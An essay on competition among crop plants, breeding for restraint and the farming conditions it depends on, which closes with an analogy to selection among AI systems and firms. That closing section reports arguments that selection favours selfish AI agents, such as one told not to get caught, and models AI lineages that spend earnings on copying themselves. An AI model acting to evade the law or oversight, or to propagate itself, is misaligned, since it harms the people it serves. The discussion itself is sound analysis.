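Breeders could shorten cereals quickly because height is easy to see. Plants also compete with their roots, their leaves and, in maize, the tassel, the spray of male flowers at the top of the stalk. Roots are the hardest of these to study because researchers have to dig them up and wash them before weighing them, and the roots of neighbouring plants tangle together.

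### Soybeans that share soil

When a plant adds a root to soil that only its own roots reach, the new root mostly takes nitrogen that the older ones would have taken anyway, so extra roots soon use more resources than they bring in. If a neighbour's roots are there too, some of the nitrogen the new root takes would otherwise have gone to the neighbour. Each plant therefore gains by growing more root than it would alone, but when both do so, they get hardly any more nitrogen.

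Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tested this on soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants each had their own soil. Others grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same. The sharing plants grew 85% more root but weighed no more in total, so the extra root came at the expense of other parts, including the seed.

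| | Plants with their own soil | Plants sharing soil |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of one seed (g) | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| Seed per plant (g), from the rows above | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The plants with their own soil produced 30% more seed, which means that sharing cost a plant about 23% of its seed.

Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructs the model behind the experiment. A plant with u units of root, in soil that holds x units in all, has a net gain of

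G = (u/x) H(x) − C(u)

H(x) is the total uptake of all the roots, which levels off as they fill the soil, and C(u) is what the plant uses on its own roots. As in Frank's formula, each plant gets a share of the group's uptake. With the values that reproduce the original calculations, a plant alone does best with 2.62 units of root. When two plants share soil, each settles at 3.02 units, about 15% more than a plant alone. When ten share, each settles at 3.40, about 30% more than a plant alone.

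The real soybeans grew far more than 15% extra. The model's values are only illustrative, so the gap does not refute it, but another cause is possible.

### Did the bigger pot cause it?

Each soybean had the same amount of soil on average, but the roots of a sharing plant could spread through twice as much. Plants tend to grow more root when they have more room, with or without a neighbour. *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a central objection to the experiment.

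More room alone would not obviously reduce seed production, but *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (2007) suggests that it could, because plants may place their roots inefficiently in a larger shared volume. Its experiments also suggested that plants alone in small compartments hold back their own root growth through chemicals the roots release. If both effects occur, plants that share soil could grow more root and less seed without racing each other for resources.

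Cabal defends the original design. He argues that the plant with its own soil shows how much root a given amount of soil needs, so two plants sharing twice the soil have overgrown if they produce more than twice as much root, whatever the cause. He also rejects adding nutrients to the shared soil to replace what a neighbour takes, because that loss drives the race. His defence assumes that a plant growing alone produces close to the ideal amount of root. The higher seed yield of those plants supports the assumption, but it does not rule out bad root placement in the shared pots.

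Chen and colleagues tried to remove the problem by giving every plant the same 4.5 litres of soil. They put two plants in each pot, separated by either plastic film, which blocked everything, or a fine mesh, which stopped roots but let water and dissolved nutrients through. With 12 pots of each kind, soybeans had about the same root and seed mass beside mesh as beside film. Sunflowers beside mesh grew slightly less root and were smaller overall.

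Cabal argues that the mesh is a good test of whether plants react to a neighbour's presence, but not of how they behave when they share soil. Chemical signals cross the mesh, but two identical plants drain their own halves at the same rate, so little water or nutrients flow across and neither plant can take much from the other. Chen and colleagues measured water and nutrients moving through their mesh, but they accept that the movement is slow and that their plants shared the soil only partly. The soybeans may therefore overgrow when they share soil and ignore a neighbour they can only detect. Different varieties or pot sizes could also explain the conflicting results.

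The disagreement is partly about what to hold constant. In *The analysis of plant root responses to nutrient concentration*, Chen, During and colleagues point out that different statistical approaches to these experiments answer different questions. To isolate how a plant responds to its neighbour, researchers need to remove the effect of soil volume. But that effect matters to a farmer, because plants in a field have access to their neighbours' soil.

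Results from other experiments vary. Chen and colleagues list oats, field mustard and two wild species whose roots seem to respond only to nutrients. Peas and common beans, like soybeans, have overproduced roots in some studies but not in others. *Corrections for rooting volume and plant size* (2015) allowed for soil volume and plant size and found that peas put a smaller share of their growth into roots beside a neighbour. Murphy and Dudley found that soybeans grew more in response to neighbouring roots, without reducing the share of growth that went to reproduction.

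Distance may account for some of this. Princeton University's *How plants compete for underground real estate affects climate change* (2020) describes an experiment in which pepper plants with neighbours grew more root close to the stem and less sideways. Their total root mass and seed numbers matched those of plants grown alone. According to the theory the team was testing, very close neighbours should overgrow their roots, while plants further apart should grow less root than a solitary plant.

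Crop plants compete above and below ground at once, but most pot experiments try to remove the competition for light. In the preprint *Belowground competition increases root allocation in agreement with game-theoretical predictions* (2025), Kopp, Anten and colleagues varied both kinds of competition in soybeans, using dividers and spacings from 3 to 24 centimetres. When the plants competed both ways, they put a larger share of their growth into roots and grew less in total. Competition for light alone had a stronger effect and shrank both shoots and roots. Soybeans in a dense field may well waste growth on roots, but on this evidence they lose more to shading.

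### Old and modern wheat

Wheat could waste growth on roots without reacting to its neighbours. If natural selection favoured large root systems for thousands of years, a landrace would inherit one and grow it wherever it was planted. Breeders could reduce root size just as they reduced height.

Zhu and Zhang (2013), in *Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy*, compared Monkhead, a landrace that farmers in north-western China grew widely from 1940 to 1970, with 92-46, a variety released in 2000. They grew four plants to a pot, each in a nylon bag that kept its roots separate but let water and nutrients pass. In pure stands, a Monkhead plant had 0.52 grams of root and 1.10 grams of seed, while a 92-46 plant had 0.15 grams of root and 1.32 grams of seed. In pots with two plants of each, Monkhead produced 2.97 grams of seed and 92-46 produced 2.23.

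The modern wheat gave 20% more grain although the whole plant weighed 28% less. Based on the published weights, the reduction in stems, leaves and chaff was more than twice the reduction in roots, so smaller roots are only part of the reason it yielded more.

Zhu and Zhang also found that 92-46 grew more root when more of its neighbours were Monkhead. They speculated that the modern wheat recognises its own kind and grows less root beside it. Monkhead may also have dried out the soil or taken more of its nutrients, which would make its neighbours grow more root. Zhu and Zhang doubted that this was the whole explanation, because 92-46 plants grown alone had not increased their root mass when water and nutrients were short.

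A follow-up experiment cast doubt on whether wheat responds strongly to neighbours of any kind. In *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition arise*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) grew the same two wheats beside a neighbour of their own variety, separated by plastic or mesh, with 20 pots for each treatment. Overall, the type of divider did not affect roots, stems, leaves or seed. The main exception was Monkhead in poor soil, which grew about 15% more stem and leaf behind the mesh. The team concluded that most of wheat's waste comes from growth a variety produces regardless of its neighbours. They also cite an analysis of 14 papers, which found that legumes such as peas and beans commonly overgrew their roots beside a neighbour, while the rice, maize and oats it covered did not.

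Other wheat experiments are less clear. Zhu, Weiner and colleagues (2022), in *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars*, also used plastic and mesh dividers. Both a landrace and a modern wheat grew more root and less shoot with mesh than with plastic, though the response was weaker in the modern wheat. But each pure-stand treatment had only three pots, so the 2023 experiment deserves more weight on this point. In *Wheat root length and not branching is altered*, wheat seedlings grew shorter main roots beside another wheat in a rich medium, and a wheat neighbour made no difference in a poor one. Neither result is what a root race would produce.

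Zhu, Weiner and colleagues have better field evidence that something besides height makes old wheat competitive. Their landrace and modern wheat were similar in height and shoot shape. When the two were sown together in equal numbers, the landrace produced about 47% more grain than half its pure-stand yield, and the modern wheat produced about 41% less than half of its own. Larger roots could explain this, but so could side shoots. In the mixture, the landrace had about five shoots per plant, while the modern wheat fell from three to one and a half.

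### Smaller roots that nobody chose

Wheat root systems have shrunk over a century of breeding in several countries. *Decreased root hydraulic traits in German winter wheat cultivars* reports on plants dug up from six varieties released between 1895 and 2002, with fewer main roots in the newer ones. In simulations based on these measurements, the oldest variety had almost twice the root length of the newest. Aziz, Palta and colleagues (2017), in *Five decades of selection for yield reduced root length density*, report a similar decline in nine Australian wheats released between 1958 and 2007. Zhu, Weiner and colleagues found that, among eight Chinese wheats, newer varieties had less root mass whether sown densely or sparsely.

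In *Evolutionary agroecology*, Zhu, Weiner and colleagues (2018) grew a historical series of Chinese wheats in chambers of gel and of soil, and found that the higher-yielding modern wheats had simpler roots that branched less and grew deeper. *Genetic Analysis of Platform-Phenotyped Root System Architecture of Bread and Durum Wheat* compared varieties registered between 1940 and 2010. It found less root growth in the newer varieties of both wheats, but deeper roots only in bread wheat.

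Breeders did not select for smaller roots directly. Huang and Zhang (2025), in *A century of winter wheat breeding decreases root hydraulic traits*, explain that breeders usually chose wheats by yield and visible traits above ground, partly because roots are hard to measure. The dwarfing genes do not seem to be responsible for the smaller roots. *Effects of breeding history and crop management on the root architecture* traces the decline in root size in British trials back to wheats from before the twentieth century, and attributes it to steady selection for yield. Plot trials probably caused the decline, because a line with more root than it needs yields less among identical neighbours.

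But large roots may have been wasteful only in modern fields. Wheat on poor, dry soil needs more root than fertilised wheat. Zhu and Zhang mention the possibility that small root systems suit irrigated, well-fertilised land, but they attribute the excess root in old wheats to competition. The results of Aziz and colleagues fit either explanation. Their newer wheats took up more nitrogen per metre of root, which could mean that the older ones had more root than they needed or that the newer ones have better roots. The University of Western Australia traces the idea of excess roots to a 1990 field study by Kadambot Siddique, one of Aziz's colleagues.

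The excess may also be smaller than it looks. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues note that old wheats are bigger plants, and bigger plants have bigger roots. After allowing for size, they found that Monkhead and 92-46 put similar shares of their growth into roots and differed in their stems and leaves.

Soybean roots, by contrast, have grown larger. *Decades of progress* (2026) reports field trials, at two sites over two years, of 24 American-type soybeans released between 1930 and 2005. From the oldest varieties to the newest, root length in the topsoil increased by 28%, and yields also rose. Science Societies, which represents American agronomists, summarises research by Bogati and colleagues (2025) that also found larger root systems in modern soybeans, though their roots respond less to conditions. Gersani and colleagues found the root race in soybeans, so if large roots were mainly waste, breeding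 for yield should have shrunk them. Soybean roots also house the bacteria that supply the plant with nitrogen, which may make a large root system more valuable in soybeans than in wheat.

Breeders may also need to distinguish two competitive abilities of a root system, suppressing neighbours and tolerating them. Salinas, Veneklaas and colleagues (2026), in *Plant Root Architectural Traits Mediate a Trade‐Off Between Suppression and Tolerance*, simulated how roots would evolve at different planting densities and found a trade-off between the two. A dense pure stand needs plants that tolerate crowding and do little to suppress each other.

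### Upright leaves

A leaf in bright sun often receives more light than it can use. Suppose a leaf's sugar production rises in proportion to the light up to half of full sun and then stops rising. A flat leaf at the top of the crop produces sugar at its maximum rate, but it wastes half its light and completely shades the leaf below. If both leaves tilt so that each square centimetre catches half of full sun, both produce at their maximum rate, and the crop makes twice as much sugar from the same sunlight. In real leaves, production levels off gradually and some light passes through, so the actual gain is smaller.

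Upright leaves help only if there are enough leaves below to use the light they let through. In a thin or very young crop, much of that light falls on bare soil. In a mixture, it may fall on a neighbour's leaves, so a plant with upright leaves competes poorly with flat-leaved plants.

But steeper leaves can also help a plant compete. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* (2025) describes shade avoidance, in which plants lift their leaves as well as stretch their stems. A wheat seedling has hardly any stem, so its height depends largely on the angle of its leaves, which is probably why steep leaves helped the young landraces in the experiments by Shan and colleagues. Later the stem determines the height, and the leaf angle mostly affects how much light gets down through the crop. A breeder who wants a less competitive wheat therefore cannot simply choose seedlings with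 steep leaves.

Breeders have not fully adopted the upright leaves of Donald's ideotype. For *The role of the ideotype in future agricultural production* (2024), researchers at the University of Nottingham grew three wheats from the official British list of recommended varieties. All three were short, at 63 to 68 centimetres, but even in the variety with the most upright leaves, only about 40% of the leaves counted as upright. Varieties get on the list by performing well in trials, whatever their shape, and flatter leaves may suit Britain's weaker sunlight. Upright leaves also protect crops from overheating at midday, which matters less in Britain.

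### Maize and the tassel

Maize carries its male and female flowers on different parts of the plant. The tassel sheds pollen into the wind, and each silk on an ear needs one grain of pollen to make a kernel. A tassel sheds far more pollen than the plant's own ear can use, so in an ordinary field a plant with a larger tassel pollinates more of its neighbours' silks. Once every silk has pollen, larger tassels add no kernels to the field as a whole, but they use sugars and shade the leaves below.

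A farmer who saves seed from the best ears does little to stop this race, because the farmer chooses only the mothers. The fathers are whichever plants shed the most successful pollen. Modern breeders control both parents when they develop a hybrid, the uniform first generation from a cross of two inbred lines. Shedding extra pollen then gives a plant no advantage, and a smaller tassel does not put it at a disadvantage. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues list smaller tassels among the changes that contributed significantly to the rise in American maize yields since the 1960s, but they do not say how much of the rise came from smaller tassels.

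Maize yields rose largely because hybrids came to tolerate dense planting. If each plant gives 150 grams of grain, a hectare with 40,000 plants yields 6 tonnes and one with 80,000 yields 12. The difficulty is keeping each plant that productive with half the room, since crowded maize plants often fail to produce a proper ear.

In 1975, Mock and Pearce described an ideal maize plant for dense planting on good land, with a small tassel, stiff upright leaves above the ear and flat leaves below it. The upper leaves let light through for the lower ones to catch. The Nottingham review lists a plant with these features among the ideotypes that researchers have proposed for major crops. Breeders could have reached similar plants without this design by selecting plants in dense test rows, which Wuest and colleagues credit for the shape of modern maize.

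Chinese wheats show the same dependence on density. In trials by Zhu, Weiner and colleagues, newer wheats outyielded older ones only at the standard sowing rate, which crowded the plants. When the researchers sowed the eight wheats at half that rate, the newer ones produced less growth above ground than the older ones, which were better at spreading to fill the gaps.

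## What a less competitive crop needs from the farmer

Short cereals give their high yields in closely tended fields. The farmer kills the weeds, sows clean seed and fertilizes the crop, and breeders replace varieties that a disease has overcome. Without that care, a short crop loses much of its advantage, and in some conditions it does worse than a tall one.

### Weeds

A field of short wheat has no tall wheat in it, but its weeds have not been bred to compete less, and they still take all the light and soil they can.

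Junglerice is a grass that infests rice fields. At Palmira in Colombia, researchers sowed 10 semi-dwarf rices in 1994 and 14 in 1995, and scattered 40 junglerice seeds per square metre over some of the plots. *Suppression of Junglerice (Echinochloa colonum (L) Link) by Integrated Rice Cultivars* (1997) reports that the weed cut yields by 27 to 62%, depending on the variety. The rices that coped best had more leaf, more side shoots and a canopy that caught more light. The trial included no tall rices, so we can't tell how much they would have lost. *Germplasm with enhanced competitiveness against weeds. Competitive Irrigated Rice with Echinochloa colona* (1995), which seems to cover an earlier stage of the same work, reports an average loss of 42% and finds that height was not closely related to how well a rice competed.

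Donald's ideotype has few, small leaves and no side shoots, so a rice built to that design would probably have needed even more weeding than the ordinary semi-dwarfs did. The three rices that competed best with junglerice (CICA 8, Eloni and CICA 9) were also among the best yielders without weeds, so their extra leaves and shoots did not obviously reduce their yield.

*Response of Rice Genotypes to Weed Competition in Dry Direct-Seeded Rice* reports that weeds reduced yields by 21 to 46% in a trial in India. The hybrid H-97158 yielded the most grain in the weed-free plots, 8.9 tonnes per hectare, but was among the varieties that lost the largest share to weeds. PR-120 yielded the most in the weedy plots, 6.7 tonnes per hectare, and had the fewest weeds at flowering. A breeder who compared only the weed-free plots would have picked the hybrid and missed how much it lost to weeds.

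To isolate the effect of height, Cousens, Rebetzke and Barnett (2003), in *Dynamics of Competition between Wheat and Oat*, used wheat lines that were almost identical apart from their dwarfing genes. In Australia, they grew each line both alone and alternating plant by plant with cultivated oats, which stood in for a weed. The table averages the results for three wheat families in 2000.

| Wheat line | Height alone (cm) | Grain per plant alone (g) | Grain per plant among oats (g) | Change |
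|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 90–105 | 2.52 | 2.15 | −15% |
| Semi-dwarf | 69–88 | 2.41 | 2.28 | −5% |
| Very short dwarf | 49–63 | 2.41 | 1.75 | −27% |

The very short wheats suffered most, while the semi-dwarfs held up about as well as the tall lines, with a difference well within the noise of the experiment. In 1999, when early drought kept all the plants small, height made no difference to which species won. Wheat of every height did better among oats than among its own kind that year, partly because the 1999 oat was a different and weaker competitor. Still, it makes sense that height matters only when plants are big enough to compete for light, as Cousens and his colleagues argue. They also sowed only about 133 plants per square metre, a third of the density of a normal intensive crop, so shading was probably milder than on most farms.

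Andrew, Storkey and Sparkes (2015), in *A review of the potential for competitive cereal cultivars as a tool*, distinguish suppressing weeds from tolerating them. A tolerant variety keeps its yield this year, but its weeds may still set seed and come back in greater numbers. Tall wheats have generally been better at both, though they yield less when there are no weeds. *A Systematic Review of Durum Wheat* cites a study in which tall lines cut the seed production of oats by 26% in bread wheat and 41% in durum. Height is not the only trait involved, however. In a comparison of thirteen American-type winter wheats that Andrew and colleagues describe, two of the shortest suppressed weeds better than many of the tall ones. Fast early growth also seems to matter a great deal, since an early lead tends to widen.

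So breeders may be able to restore some of the lost competitiveness without bringing back the long stem. According to *The Remarkable Journey of a Weed*, two competitive wheats in New South Wales reduced ryegrass growth by 50 to 57% compared with two weaker ones, and yielded twice as much in the same conditions. *Performance of Newly Developed Weed-Competitive Rice Cultivars* (Dimaano, Ali and colleagues, 2017) describes work in the Philippines to breed rice that competes better with weeds.

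Farmers can also sow more seed. Each crop plant then has less room, but together the plants cover the ground sooner and leave less light for weeds. This solution suits less competitive plants best, because the crop as a whole competes strongly with weeds even though each plant competes weakly.

Most farmers rely on herbicides instead, but these are becoming less effective. Andrew and colleagues report that herbicide-resistant black-grass grows on at least 16,000 farms in 34 UK counties, and that chemists have struggled to find herbicides that work in new ways. In Greece, farmers could halve the recommended dose only with competitive wheats.

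### When the weed is rice

Weedy rice is harder to control than junglerice because it belongs to the same species as the crop, so a herbicide that spares the crop usually spares the weed too. *Advances in Research on the Biological Characteristics of Weedy Rice* describes seedlings that come up two to three days before the crop, grow taller, and photosynthesise 8 to 60% faster. Weedy rice can also emerge from deeper in the soil. In a Brazilian pot experiment, Leitão Filho, Banzato and colleagues found that red-grained weedy rice sharply reduced the roots and side shoots of the rice growing with it (*Estudos de competição entre o arroz vermelho e o arroz cultivado*, 1972).

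Weedy rice can be about as tall as the crop. *Characterization of functional trait diversity among Indian cultivated and weedy rice populations* found that 57% of the weedy populations stood between 75 and 95 centimetres, while most of the cultivated rices were between 82 and 92. The weedy ones produced more side shoots. A weeder can't pick out these plants by their height, and they compete with the crop through their extra shoots.

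*Italian weedy rice* describes two explanations for the origin of weedy rice, both with experimental support. In one, a wild relative invades the fields and crosses with the crop. In the other, the crop itself mutates, and the mutants adapt to living as weeds. If the second explanation is right even some of the time, a farmer who has cleared every weed can still end up with competitors, because the crop can produce them.

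### Clean seed

Once tall plants get into seed that a farmer resows, the share of short plants soon falls. The breeder therefore keeps a small stock of plants that match the variety, and seed growers multiply it over a few generations. Inspectors check the fields and the seed, and farmers buy the last generation as certified seed. Each purchase replaces the farmer's stock with plants only a few generations away from the breeder's.

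Other types get in through grain left in a drill or combine, through plants that sprout from last year's spilled grain, and through pollen from a neighbouring field. For self-fertilising crops such as wheat and rice, a narrow gap between seed crops and careful cleaning of machinery prevent most of this mixing. Maize needs a much wider gap because the wind carries its pollen. Seed growers also walk their fields before harvest and pull out off-types, the plants that don't match the variety.

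Seed purity matters because a small contamination grows with each resowing. In Kawano and Tanaka's fertilised rice mixture, a tall plant set about 1.8 times as many seeds as a short one. At that ratio, one tall plant in a thousand becomes about one in 55 after five resowings and one in four after ten. A lone tall plant with only short neighbours would probably do even better. Buying new seed every few years brings the contamination back to nearly zero.

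Growers can spot a tall off-type at once, but one with an oversized root system looks like every other plant. Such off-types stay rare only because the breeder selected against them and few generations have passed since.

Hybrid maize is protected in a different way, because farmers buy new seed every year. If they resow the grain, the next crop is a mix of different plants and yields less. Farmers who grow self-fertilising wheat or rice don't have this reason to buy new seed, and many save their own.

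### Nitrogen

Semi-dwarf wheat stays upright under heavy fertiliser, but the dwarfing genes also seem to make each plant worse at taking up nitrogen. *Allele mining of TaGRF-2D gene 5'-UTR in Triticum aestivum and Aegilops tauschii* cites comparisons of nearly identical lines in which the semi-dwarfs took up less nitrogen and responded less to high doses. The altered proteins that shorten the stem appear to be the cause, because they also inhibit GRF4, a protein that switches on genes for using nitrogen.

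*Q&A*, an overview of modern crop breeding, argues the opposite, that short wheats use nitrogen better and keep it from polluting nearby land, because tall ones fall over and waste it. Both views can be right, since a tall plant that stays standing may take up more nitrogen, but a tall field that has fallen over makes poor use of what it took up. Borlaug's figures, which show the new wheats producing at least twice as much grain per kilo of nitrogen as the old ones, are for whole fields on farms. So short wheat is probably better at high doses of nitrogen and may be worse at low doses.

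Breeders are trying to get the short stem without this drawback. Song, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing brassinosteroid signalling enhances grain yield in semi-dwarf wheat*, studied a Chinese wheat that had lost a stretch of about 500,000 DNA letters. The loss removed the altered version of one of the two usual dwarfing genes, so the plants should have been tall. But it also removed a gene that helps the plant respond to brassinosteroids, another group of growth hormones, and this kept them short. Compared with a nearly identical line that carried the usual dwarfing gene, the new type took up nitrogen faster and yielded 12.1% more on average in standard field plots. It stood up in dense plots where the other line fell over. In a smaller trial, its yield advantage grew from 8.4% at low density to 11.9% at high density.

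Song and colleagues found the deletion in only 12 of 556 wheats from around the world, and all 12 were Chinese. In rice, researchers have had some success by raising the amount of GRF4 while keeping the short stem, according to *The legacies of the "Father of Hybrid Rice"*.

### Deep sowing and drought

Where the topsoil dries out, farmers sow deeper to reach moisture. The usual dwarfing genes make this harder because they shorten the coleoptile, the sheath around the seedling's first leaf. If the coleoptile stops short of the surface, the soft leaf has to push through the soil itself, and many seedlings die or come up late. *Impact of "Green Revolution" gene Rht-B1b on coleoptile length of wheat* (2023) reports that about 60% of the world's crops come from dry and semi-dry regions, so this is a large problem.

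Amram, Fadida-Myers and colleagues tested it in Israel in *Effect of GA-sensitivity on wheat early vigor and yield components* (2015), sowing 17 wheats 2 and 10 centimetres deep. Seven were modern semi-dwarfs with one of the usual dwarfing genes. The other ten, mostly traditional varieties, still responded normally to the growth hormone gibberellin.

| | Semi-dwarfs | Other wheats |
|---|---|---|
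| Average coleoptile length (cm) | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Seedlings from 10 cm, as a share of those from 2 cm | 52% | 74% |
| Grain lost by sowing at 10 cm | 66.7% | 33.9% |

The two groups differ in far more than their dwarfing genes, so some of the gap may have other causes. One semi-dwarf, Omer, came up nearly as well as the other group and lost only 39% of its grain, although its coleoptile was as short as the other semi-dwarfs'.

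Other dwarfing genes do not shorten the coleoptile. Rht18 shortened wheat almost exactly as much as a standard gene in both dry and irrigated trials, according to *Towards the replacement of wheat 'Green Revolution' genes* (2021), which also calls for large yield trials before breeders switch. Rht13 shortens the plant mostly late in the season, so the seedling grows normally. *An autoactive NB-LRR gene causes Rht13 dwarfism in wheat* (2022) cites yield gains of 18 to 21% in Australia. It also cites falls of 26 to 29% in grain per plant in north-west China, though a standard dwarfing gene reduced it by about as much there. Song and colleagues' new type may not solve the coleoptile problem, because when they knocked out the brassinosteroid gene in another wheat, its coleoptiles became shorter.

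There is less evidence on drought after the seedling stage. In the dry season of 1999, Cousens and colleagues' tall and semi-dwarf lines gave almost the same grain per plant when grown alone, 1.20 and 1.25 grams, while the very short dwarf gave 0.61. This suggests that in a drought one dwarfing gene reduces yield little and extreme shortness reduces it a lot, although the result comes from one family of wheat in one season. Vigorous early growth could help in dry places by shading the soil and cutting evaporation, but it could also use up the water before the grain fills, which is the race for soil water that Denison described.

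### Disease

Identical plants are vulnerable to the same diseases, and neighbouring farms often sow the same varieties. In 2025, a new strain of yellow rust, a fungus that attacks the leaves, overcame a resistance gene called Yr15. FarmingUK's *New yellow rust strain leaves half of UK wheat crop exposed* reports that the gene had protected over half of the country's wheat area, including the three best-selling varieties. Tall varieties that all relied on Yr15 would have been just as exposed as short ones. But a farmer who wants a field without tall competitors needs plants that are uniform at least in height, and in practice they are uniform in most other genes as well.

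One dwarfing gene, Rht-D1b, does seem to make wheat more prone to disease. When researchers in Canada tested a collection of mostly Brazilian wheats, those with the gene had more Fusarium head blight, a disease of the ear, and more of the toxin it leaves in the grain. *Characterization of Brazilian spring wheat germplasm* reports no such effect for the other common dwarfing gene, Rht-B1b, so breeders could avoid the problem by choosing that one.

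To repair the resistance that Yr15 provided, a team led by the John Innes Centre, a British plant research institute, is looking for new resistance genes in a collection of old landraces. Breeders have also added varieties with other defences. According to FarmingUK's *New wheat hits 100% untreated yield benchmark in AHDB crop lists*, one wheat on the 2027/28 British list, KWS Checkmate, yielded as much without fungicide as the control varieties did with it. That claim comes from a company that markets crop seed, but it is based on official trials. Breeders will have to keep adding new defences because the fungus will keep evolving.

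### Which costs come from the plant

Critics of the Green Revolution blame it for polluted water, drained wells, lost crop diversity and a widening gap between richer and poorer farmers, but only some of these problems follow from growing short plants.

The clearest environmental charge against short crops is pollution. *Rapid Visual Detection of High Nitrogen-Use Efficiency Gene OsGRF4 in Rice* lists air pollution, acid soils and the overgrowth of algae in lakes and rivers among the results of heavy nitrogen use. Too much nitrogen also makes crops more vulnerable to disease and insects, according to the paper, which leads to more pesticide use. Short plants made the pollution possible, since farmers had reason to apply such doses only because these plants could stand up under them, but cheap fertiliser and advice to use a lot of it determined how much there was. Herbicides are a similar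 case. Irrigation was almost entirely responsible for the drained wells, and it would have raised the yields of tall wheat too.

Diversity was lost because a few varieties that sold everywhere replaced many landraces. Breeders could in principle have put dwarfing genes into many local wheats instead. The loss matters in practice now, because the John Innes team is looking for rust resistance in landraces that survive only in collections.

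Small farmers could sow the new wheat as easily as large ones, but the fertiliser and wells that went with it took money or credit, and the early gains came mostly from irrigated land. *Evolution of DELLA function and signaling in land plants* credits the Green Revolution with a large fall in world food prices, which helped poor people who bought their food. Farmers on dry land who sold grain got the lower price without the bigger harvest. The plant itself was part of the problem, because the early semi-dwarfs emerged poorly when sown deep and competed weakly with weeds. This made them least useful to the farmers with the least water and the least money for herbicide.

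### Five conditions

Taken together, the crop case suggests that restraint among plants pays, and lasts, under five conditions.

| Condition | How a cereal field meets it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control over reproduction | Breeders and seed growers decide which plants supply the seed | Tall plants spread each time the farmer resows |
| Uniformity | Every plant has the same genes for height | Tall neighbours take the short plants' light |
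| Suppression of outsiders | The farmer uses herbicide, weeding or dense sowing | Weeds take a large part of the harvest |
| A measurable collective output | Breeders weigh the grain from whole plots | Breeders judge single plants and tend to keep the competitive ones |
| A selector who does not compete in the field | The breeder gains nothing when one plant beats its neighbour | The plants that win the contest choose the next generation |

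A farmer who selects plants doesn't compete with them, but can achieve little without a way to measure the whole group's output. Early farmers had no such measure, and their wheat became more competitive. The need for a uniform crop also conflicts with the need to protect it from disease, because a uniform crop is the easiest for a fungus to attack.

A breeder who weighs grain from weeded, well-fertilised plots will end up with plants that need weeding and fertiliser. The Indian trial would have led a breeder to do this. Breeders can select for restraint because they are removed from the field, but they also don't lose a harvest when the weeds come back, so it is easy for them to miss how restraint can harm the farmer.

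## The argument from crops to AI systems and firms

A developer who chooses which AI systems to copy, or a regulator who decides which firms may operate, is a little like a breeder and might also select for restraint.

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full. An article from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research group, comes fairly close. It compares the oversized tassels of maize with the huge antlers of the extinct Irish elk, which natural selection also favoured regardless of their effect on the species, but it covers only plants and animals. The argument here therefore joins two separate literatures. It combines work on crops by breeders and ecologists such as Denison, Weiner and Biernaskie with work by writers who treat AI development as a kind of evolution and mostly take their examples from lions, cuckoos and web browsers.

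### Selection among AI systems and firms

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection, with or without genes, if its members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems on old ones or imitate their rivals' systems, and users adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will act on AI systems and that only its strength is uncertain.

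He expects it to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

Hendrycks thinks that nearly all selection in the AI industry amounts to natural selection, even though people choose which systems to build, just as breeders choose which wheat to sow. Developers have to keep up with their rivals, and one who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive system while someone else builds the selfish version. He adds that a system is hard to withdraw once people depend on it. Similarly, early farmers controlled the seed, but their wheat still became more competitive.

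The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn applies the same reasoning to firms in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025). He uses "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards behaviour harmful to others, and "Darwinian angel" for one that rewards mutually beneficial cooperation. Firms copy one another's strategies, as social media companies did when charging advertisers per click proved profitable. Rönn sees a Darwinian demon among AI companies. He says the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed a statement that AI could threaten human existence, but none signed an open letter calling for a pause. He argues that a company that paused alone would find it harder to attract money and staff.

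In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each hectare than hunter-gatherers did, so they grew more numerous and won the fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

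Assadi describes three things that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination among states or other groups could do the same without a central authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and survive. If at least one of these is necessary, the chance that competition decides the future is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who gives each a 30% chance, supposing the others have failed, gets a minimum of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figure.

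### When selection favours helping people

Biernaskie's plants compete less when their neighbours are close relatives. Hendrycks thinks relatedness would not protect people from AI systems, because we share too little with them and similar systems would favour their own kind.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe another way selection could favour AI systems that help people. Their model follows a lineage, a large group of copies that share the same software and infrastructure. In each training cycle, a copy either uses all its earnings to make more copies or uses a fraction c of them to help people. Occasionally, with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once. Copies then survive only if either the lineage or people restore them. The probability that people restore a copy is s if it helped them and 1 − s if it did not.

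If people give no other rewards, the share of copies that help settles at

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here a is the lineage's own capacity to restore copies and h is people's capacity to restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, no copies help. The table uses a 2% chance of failure, a value from one of Lo and Zhao's illustrations, and assumes that helping costs a copy a tenth of its earnings.

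| Accuracy of people's choices (s) | AI capacity to restore itself, relative to people's (a/h) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

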